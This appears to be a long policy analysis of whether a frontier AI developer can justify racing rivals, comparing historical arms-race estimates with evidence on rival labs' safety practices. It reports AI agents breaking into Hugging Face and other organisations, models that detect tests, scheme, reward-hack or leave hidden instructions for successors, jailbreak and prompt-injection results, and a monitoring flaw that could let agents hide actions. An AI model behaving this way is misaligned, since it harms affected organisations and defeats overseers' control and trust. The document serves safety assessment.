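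The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for a long time. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the head of one of its institutes defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Soviet scientists had attended the Asilomar conference in 1975 while their government was preparing to use the same new genetic techniques in weapons. Even the successful moratorium therefore covered only the research that people could see.

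This looks like the strongest historical support for the claim that others will go ahead anyway. The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in showing restraint, and the United States took two decades to find out for certain. But this does not show that American restraint caused the Soviet build-up. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and influential Soviet biologists wanted money for the new genetics. People who worked in the programme have also said that they assumed the Americans had only hidden theirs.

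It doesn't show that the United States should have continued, either. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that American research would mainly show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. An American programme would have added its own risk of accidents and leaks, and there is little reason to think it would have ended the Soviet one. The claim's first two premises were true of the Soviet Union, but the fourth, that going ahead stops the rival or makes it less dangerous, was probably false.

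### Which of these AI resembles

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biological weapons, after 1969 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break ranks | Many university laboratories | Mainly one rival government | About eight companies near the frontier, and possibly governments |
| Could they gain in secret? | Hardly, since credit came from publishing | Yes | Yes from internal use, but not from sales |
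| Money at stake | Very little | Very little, though the military value seemed high | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Did others hold back too? | Yes | No | They copied one safeguard; nobody can show that they copied a delay |

Many laboratories in several countries stopped while a single government carried on, even though one might expect restraint to spread more easily when there are few parties to persuade. Visibility and what each party stood to gain by abandoning restraint distinguish these two cases better than the number of actors does. Two cases can't prove a rule, and a community of university scientists differs from a superpower in many other ways.

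AI partly resembles both cases. A company that wants to earn money from a model has to release it, so competitors soon find out, as Berg's colleagues would have. Training and internal use are much easier to hide. A developer that secretly used a new model to speed up its own research would benefit immediately, as the Soviet Union expected to benefit from a hidden arsenal. Large data centres are harder to conceal than a few fermenters, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

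In terms of profit, AI is closer to the insulin race of 1977 than to the moratorium of 1974 or the weapons programmes. Rules survived the insulin race, though the competitors tested them. There are few enough capable AI developers for them all to talk to one another, if the law allows it, but still enough for one refusal to matter.

This fits what happened in 2026. OpenAI matched the measure that was public and took little time, but nobody demonstrably matched slower training, which delays a company more and is invisible to outsiders. An assessor should therefore leave voluntary slowing out of the central estimate for American rivals as well as Chinese ones, unless it can be checked. Amodei draws much the same conclusion about an agreement with China. In a passage that WKAR quotes, he says it would need either "ironclad verifiability" or limits modest enough that cheating would not be a mortal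 threat. The 1972 convention met neither condition, because its ban was total and it had no means of verification.

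## Judging rivals' safety practices from outside

The claim's third premise is that the rival would be less safe than the leader. Benchmarks measure what a rival's models can do, but nothing similar measures how carefully the rival builds and runs them. An assessor would need to know at least five things about a rival, and outsiders can see only part of each.

| What the assessor needs to know | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
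|---|---|---|
| How the rival tests models before using them | Results it publishes, and independent tests after release | Results it leaves out, and tests before internal use |
| How it trains models | Occasional research papers | Whether training rewards cheating, and whether models rehearse the public tests |
| How it monitors its own use of AI | Very little, unless it invites evaluators in | How many AI agents it runs, what they can reach, and how many of their actions anyone checks |
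| How well it protects its models | Break-ins that become public | Its actual defences, and thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Whether it would stop | Written promises and announced pauses | Warnings that managers overruled |

Outsiders can judge fairly accurately how well a released model resists misuse. They know much less about how a developer trains its models and uses them internally, which matters more for the risk that an AI will escape control. An assessor may therefore have good evidence that a rival is worse at preventing misuse, but almost none about whether it is worse at preventing loss of control.

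### Frameworks and system cards

The easiest evidence to find is what a developer publishes about itself. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with a published safety framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese company.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for that project, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

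Anthropic's framework was 16 points above the median and 66 points short of full marks. This supports the claim that Anthropic had promised more than its rivals, but doesn't show that it was safe. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and warn that a company's practice may differ from them. Their scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Some of the gaps are directly relevant to the claim about rivals. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors' risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that this could let standards fall across the whole industry, since each company would still look acceptable compared with the others.

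A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and reports its safety tests, some of which are run by outside groups. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for independent groups to test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, its tendency to deceive, and its skill at planning laboratory work and cyberattacks. The groups used their own methods, but OpenAI chose the groups and decided what access to give them.

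Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover more than a system card does, including unreleased models that Anthropic thinks add significantly to the risk. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. But Anthropic judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which they compare to "grading its own homework".

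### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

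The following table also gives the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for the summer of the year before.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
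| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | D− | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, an American company, and the French developer Mistral came last. If Anthropic held back, some of the least careful companies on this list would be in democratic countries. These grades don't support an argument that equates "less safe" with "Chinese".

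Anthropic's lead also depends heavily on its openness. It led DeepSeek by about 2.6 grade points in information sharing, but by only about 1.3 in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very capable AI, because no company scored above a D+ there. The overall score therefore exaggerates the difference between the two companies for an assessor worried about loss of control.

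A company that stays silent about its safety practices gets a lower score from the Future of Life Institute, whether or not those practices are poor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the institute's questionnaire, but the other four companies, including xAI, didn't. xAI had answered in every earlier edition, so part of the fall in its score from 1.23 to 0.65 may reflect lost information rather than worse behaviour. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose that.

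The index doesn't grade Moonshot, the closest Chinese rival. Using the average grade of the other Chinese companies instead would be a guess.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. But three of the four companies held back a model or paused some training within the next few months. A written promise to stop is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will. Its past behavior when stopping was expensive is better evidence, though few rivals have faced that choice in public.

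### Tests of released models

Independent testers can check a released model without its developer's help. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow hostile instructions that testers had planted in their work.

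CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models is the clearest public evidence that a Chinese developer's models were less safe than American ones. CAISI ran the downloadable versions on its own computers, so it did not test the extra filters in DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek has described R1 without those filters as only moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The unfiltered version is the right one to test for an open-weight model, because a criminal can download it and run it without the filters.

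Later tests show large differences between American companies too. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily claim that the technology doesn't exist.

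Companies rank differently on different safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results for 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, began publishing in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet two other Google models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions. These attacks succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

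An assessor should pick the test that matches the danger. Jailbreak results matter if the worry is that a would-be poisoner could get help from the model. Reward hacking matters more for loss of control, since an agent that cheats to pass a test may also break other rules to reach a goal. Averaging the two results could hide a serious weakness in either.

The US government can see some American models before the public does. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government wanted time to assess the model. American officials have no such arrangement with Moonshot or DeepSeek and have to wait for a release, so they probably know more about the leader's unreleased models than about a foreign rival's.

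### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. They switched off some of the outer safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. This is the closest two leading companies have come to directly checking the third premise.

Neither company did clearly better. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 did. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. VentureBeat concluded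 that models trained to reason at length resisted jailbreaks well.

OpenAI made both the best-behaved model in Anthropic's tests and some of the worst. A single model's behaviour is therefore a poor basis for ranking its maker, even when the tester is a well-informed competitor. Both companies had also released newer models by the time they published their results, so the comparison was slightly out of date.

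Anthropic said such tests work better when organisations compare their methods, because designing the scenarios involves so many choices. For the same reason, a leader that judges a rival only with its own tests will tend to look for failures it has already learned to prevent in its own models. Exchanging tests reduces this problem, because each side also faces tests the other designed.

### What is known about Chinese developers

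The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai had promised to publish one when it signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 under its older name, Zhipu. All three companies were also among 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency in December 2024.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a detailed safety framework written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red one. This shows that Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously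 and can test for them. But the framework doesn't bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so an assessor shouldn't count it as evidence of those companies' own safety practices.

Concordia AI also tests models from several countries for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. Its work is useful because it applies the same tests to Chinese and American models, and because it can read Chinese companies' documents and talk to their staff. Like CAISI, though, it tests models that developers have released.

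Chinese companies face binding rules that many of their American competitors don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Chinese requirements to label AI content and report incidents give companies there a stronger baseline on some indicators. Chinese developers must also assess their public chatbots and register them with the authorities. These assessments focus on what the chatbots might say, including politically forbidden content, and the results are not public.

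China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, does not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Officials could still intervene through other laws, but an assessor can't infer from strict rules on public chatbots that anyone supervises the research agents a Chinese developer uses internally.

The 2026 reviewers found some good practice. Z.ai had ways to respond to incidents and to limit threats from internal use, and Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The evidence supports the claims that Chinese developers publish less about safety and that DeepSeek's models, at least in 2025, were much easier to misuse. It does not establish how the developers handle their most capable models in private.

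### From a released model to an unreleased one

The claim that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway is about their next systems, which no outsider has tested. Inferring the safety of those systems from the rivals' current products is risky.

Models can recognise tests. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive AI, trained o3 to stop withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to notice tests might partly explain the fall. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers checked this by editing a model's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer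 when they added them. The problem seems to be growing. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

Developers can also train a model on the kind of test it will face. John Steidley of Palisade Research, cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone with access to the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

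A model may also behave differently during training than in the finished product. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. The same model's safeguards held against outside attackers in FAR.AI's test, but that did not mean training had gone smoothly, and no customer could have discovered the problem.

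Developers often run unreleased models with fewer restrictions and more access than the models they offer customers. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A developer may also release its safest models and withhold the troublesome ones, so the products that outsiders test may be safer than the models it keeps.

Passing a public safety test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose careful developers pass a certain test 90% of the time and careless ones 70% of the time, because the test is easy to train for. An assessor who initially thinks a rival is equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the chance that it is careful to only 56% after a pass, but should raise the chance that it is careless to 75% after a failure. These percentages are invented, but a failure is realistically more informative than a pass wherever passing is easy. DeepSeek's poor results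 in 2025 therefore deserve more weight than a good result from its next model would.

### What the leaders missed about themselves

A leader that claims to be safer than its rivals is also making a claim about itself. It has far better access to its own systems than to theirs, but events in 2026 showed that companies had incomplete knowledge even of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission. The table gives the dates of several cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

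| What happened | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents took over a German software wiki as a message board | Over the summer | By early September | By 7 September |
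| OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Over the summer | By late September | By 29 September |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |

OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI noticed its own September training incident much sooner and stopped the run, which suggests that its monitoring had improved, although one quick discovery doesn't prove it. At Anthropic, more than 12 weeks may have passed between the earliest break-in and the disclosure, and the company reported a fourth case in September.

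The full number of cases at OpenAI is uncertain. Parrack reports that by the end of October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. He lists other targets, including American census data and a parks app run by the Australian state of New South Wales. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's figure is an allegation in a lawsuit, and a single incident can affect several organisations, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

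Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in the Future of Life Institute's index that July. The index's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The panel graded how widely OpenAI tested its models and how much it let outsiders test them. Neither measure shows whether a company can keep hundreds of agents inside a test environment or notice when they leave it.

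A developer that runs more agents has more chances for something to go wrong, and one that searches its records finds more of the incidents it had. The companies with the most reported incidents are therefore not necessarily the least safe. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have had fewer incidents, or they may not have looked for them. A fair comparison would need to know how many incidents each company has for a given amount of agent activity, and what share of them its monitoring catches. Nobody has published either figure for both a leader and a rival.

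How the incidents affect the claim depends on their cause. If the leader's system carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and the rival's 10%, as in the earlier example, going ahead is safer as long as it cuts the rival's risk to below 6%. If the incidents reveal a weakness specific to the leader and double its risk to 8%, going ahead has to cut the rival's risk to below 2%. But if they reveal a problem with the way everyone trains agents, the estimate for the rival should rise as well. Doubling both risks widens the gap between them from 6 to 12 percentage points.

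Several companies that train agents in similar ways had the same kind of trouble, so some of the causes are probably common to the industry. That is a reason to raise the risk estimate for every company and widen its range, but not to assume that the leader is still safer by the same margin as before. A company that says it would handle a dangerous model better than its rivals should be able to show how quickly it finds out when its agents misbehave.

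### Sending evaluators inside

The surest way to learn about training and internal use is to put independent people inside the company. METR tried this on a small scale between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months.

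The attack on Hugging Face came four months later. METR's warning was about the same general problem, agents acting without permission, and was based on inside access that graders of public documents did not have.

The pilot still can't be used to rank the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved METR's use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions helped get four competitors to take part, but testing the third premise requires comparing them.

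In a second pilot, which looked at one company in more depth, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

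On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It also plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
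- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what the public will learn. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and may speak only to employees OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm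 something and how redactions weaken its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but considers the terms weaker than Sam Altman's September promise. Still, TecnoAndroid notes that OpenAI appears to have been the first to act on Anthropic's proposal. Apollo's four-month period can't end before mid-March 2027, so in December 2026 an assessor could use the terms of access, but not the findings, as evidence.

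To test the third premise, the same evaluators would have to ask the same questions at the leader and at the rival. They could record how long each company takes to discover an agent's misbehaviour, what share of agents' actions its monitoring covers, and how often it has stopped a training run because of a warning. The companies could answer without revealing their training methods, which might ease their fear, mentioned in The Straits Times, that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Without evaluators at xAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek, the public will learn much more from the new access about OpenAI than about the companies it might be compared with.

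### Disclosure laws and the incident channel

Laws can require disclosures from companies that would never invite an evaluator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These are the risks outsiders know least about, but the summaries go to officials and not to the public.

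The law has other gaps. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring can report late without breaking the rule. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. A break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which could exclude a small but capable start-up.

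The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or will be. If several states ask for similar reports, companies will find it harder to keep an incident quiet. But the laws will improve comparisons with foreign rivals only if those rivals do enough business in America to be covered.

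The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in Europe, wherever it is based. Its duties for such models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and reports on their models. Meta refused to sign the code. Mistral signed it and still came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a signature is weak evidence of good practice. The reports would be much better evidence, but the AI Office receives them in confidence.

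Outside audits have less legal backing. Six American technology companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls under the White House accord of September 2026, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of meeting that commitment. The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether auditors will use a common standard. Without one, an assessor can't compare one company's audit with another's.

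The most promising development for judging Chinese rivals is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. If each government told the other when an AI system escaped its developer's control, American officials would get evidence about internal use at Chinese companies that they can't get from released models. In December the channel was too new to provide evidence about any company. Its value will depend on whether Chinese developers notice such incidents and report them to Beijing.

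## Allowing for errors in how leaders see their rivals

Estimates of how close a rival is, how careful it is and how it would respond to restraint all involve guesses about things the rival keeps private. Later evidence has sometimes shown how far off people's past guesses about competitors and enemies were.

### What Italian firms believed about their competitors

The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary companies. For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added questions to a Bank of Italy survey and analysed the answers of about 3,000 firms. They asked each firm what share of similar companies, potentially its competitors, used robots or AI. They then told a random half of the firms the figure from the previous year's survey, and asked every firm about its plans for 2027.

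Among the firms that received no information, 93% had guessed too low and 5% too high. The average guess was 24.6 percentage points below the survey figure. On average, these firms thought that 19% of their competitors would use AI or robots by 2027, yet 52% of the firms planned to use generative AI themselves. Part of that difference may come from the survey's wording, which counted a firm's own small trials as use. Firms may not have counted their competitors' trials the same way.

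Learning the real figure raised the share of firms intending to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans for AI did not clearly change, although the study was too imprecise to rule out a rise of several percentage points. Cullen and colleagues don't yet know whether the firms acted on these intentions. Most firms could go back and change their first guess after seeing the real figure, so the researchers measured the errors only in the half that weren't shown it.

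A follow-up covering 3,300 firms in 12 EU countries did find an effect on AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, firms that learned the real figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) estimate that a firm's expected AI investment rate rises by 0.57 points for every extra point in the share of domestic peers it expects to invest, while foreign peers had no significant effect.

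These firms were buying technology, whereas AI developers are inventing it and watch one another far more closely, so an assessor can't apply the 24.6-point figure to them. The firms' response to the correction is more relevant, because a leader that learns its rivals are closer than it thought may speed up. Publishing an accurate estimate can therefore affect the race. The domestic result also raises the possibility that American developers respond mainly to one another, even when they talk about China.

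### The German atomic bomb

Governments preparing for war have often made the opposite mistake. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had real grounds for worry. According to HistoryNet, German physicists were known to have started uranium research two years before the Americans, and Germany had quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. But Compton had seen no intelligence about a German bomb, and assumed the Germans knew what he knew and were acting on it.

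Germany had the knowledge to attempt a bomb but decided against it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and it never built an industrial programme. British intelligence worked this out by the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept the British conclusion as final while any real doubt remained.

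The proof came from the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who recalls finding documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. By then the Americans had spent about two years racing a bomb programme that did not exist, and their own first test was still eight months away.

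The discovery hardly affected the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, later explaining that he no longer had a reason to be there, but the others carried on. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which had no prospect of building one during the war. A project that begins as a response to a rival acquires other purposes, so a better estimate of the rival may come too late to influence it.

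### The missile gap

The American forecasts of Soviet missiles are the best-documented case, because the forecasters wrote down numbers and later analysts counted the launchers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it put the first satellites into orbit. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) identifies the December 1957 estimate as the worst. That estimate indicated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

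By February 1960 the American intelligence agencies had lowered their forecast of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the lowered forecast with the actual number.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
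| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and the one for mid-1963 about four to five times.

In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 missiles for mid-1963, the head of the CIA thought 400 most likely, and the Army and Navy chose 200. Even the lowest figure was more than twice the actual number.

The estimates improved suddenly in 1961, when satellites photographed the areas where missiles were likely to be and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the great Soviet missile force was a bluff. That September's estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put current strength at 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The actual figure was 91. The Air Force still dissented and predicted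 about 250.

More analysis of the old evidence would not have achieved this. In February 1960 the CIA's missile analysts thought that even tripling their number would probably not speed up progress much. They needed to see the sites. Someone assessing a rival AI developer is in a similar position, because careful modelling of the same public scores can't reveal what the developer is doing in private.

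### The Soviet bomb and DeepSeek-R1

Leaders have also underestimated rivals. American experts expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The historian Houghton notes that this surprise came after American intelligence had correctly established the state of the German programme in 1944.

The AI industry had a similar surprise in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 to compete with o1, a model OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, reducing the company's value by about $590 billion. That fall is a poor measure of how badly the industry had misjudged DeepSeek, because investors were reacting largely to reports that DeepSeek had needed very few chips.

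An earlier statement by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gives a better measure. In May 2024 he put the United States two or three years ahead of China in AI, when the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 14 months. In November 2024 Schmidt said that China had caught up remarkably fast, and DeepSeek published a preview of R1 the same month. R1's release in January should therefore have surprised people less than it did.

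Many observers then overcorrected. They took DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million as the full cost of its success, but it covered only the final training of the model underlying R1 and excluded research, staff and chip purchases. RAND's prediction that China would probably match American models in 2025 also came after the surprise, in the following spring. Estimates made just after a surprise need as much scrutiny as the earlier ones it discredited.

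The Soviet Union and DeepSeek both benefited from the leader's work. Soviet spies had passed on details of the American bomb, and OpenAI had shown that training models to reason at length was worthwhile. An estimate based only on a rival's own money, staff and equipment leaves out this help, so it will tend to underestimate the rival's speed.

These famous cases can't show how often estimates go wrong, because people remember the failures more than the successes. They do show that no single correction, such as always adding three months to the gap, would fix every estimate. The United States overestimated two secret weapons programmes, underestimated another, and took two decades to establish the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

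### Why the estimates went wrong

Secrecy left American analysts with little evidence, and they disagreed about what the lack of it meant. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected missile locations and confirmed only the known test range. According to the CIA's later review, they did not take the lack of firm evidence to mean that nothing was there. Yet they had calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would have been hard to hide.

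A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the searchers would probably have found something if it was there. If they have an even chance of spotting any one site, they will miss a single site half the time, but if there are ten sites, they will miss them all only about once in 1,000 searches. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they aren't if the rival knows where the searchers are looking. By the same reasoning, a search for secret AI projects that finds nothing is weak evidence against one hidden data centre but much stronger evidence against a large network of them.

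Rivals also control much of what outsiders see. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten bombers appear to have flown past in different formations at a Soviet air display in 1955, making them look like at least 20. Observers inferred that up to 40 might exist. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim. An AI start-up that needs investors also has reasons to look as if it has caught up, and it chooses which benchmark results to publish.

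Analysts may also assume that a rival would do what they would do in its place. The first Soviet ICBM performed well in tests, so American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to build it in large numbers. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few, because it was cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller missile. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that analysts also placed "considerable reliance" on the comparison with American technology when they estimated the missile's accuracy. An American developer that considers superintelligence the greatest prize in history can make the same mistake about Beijing, which may have other priorities.

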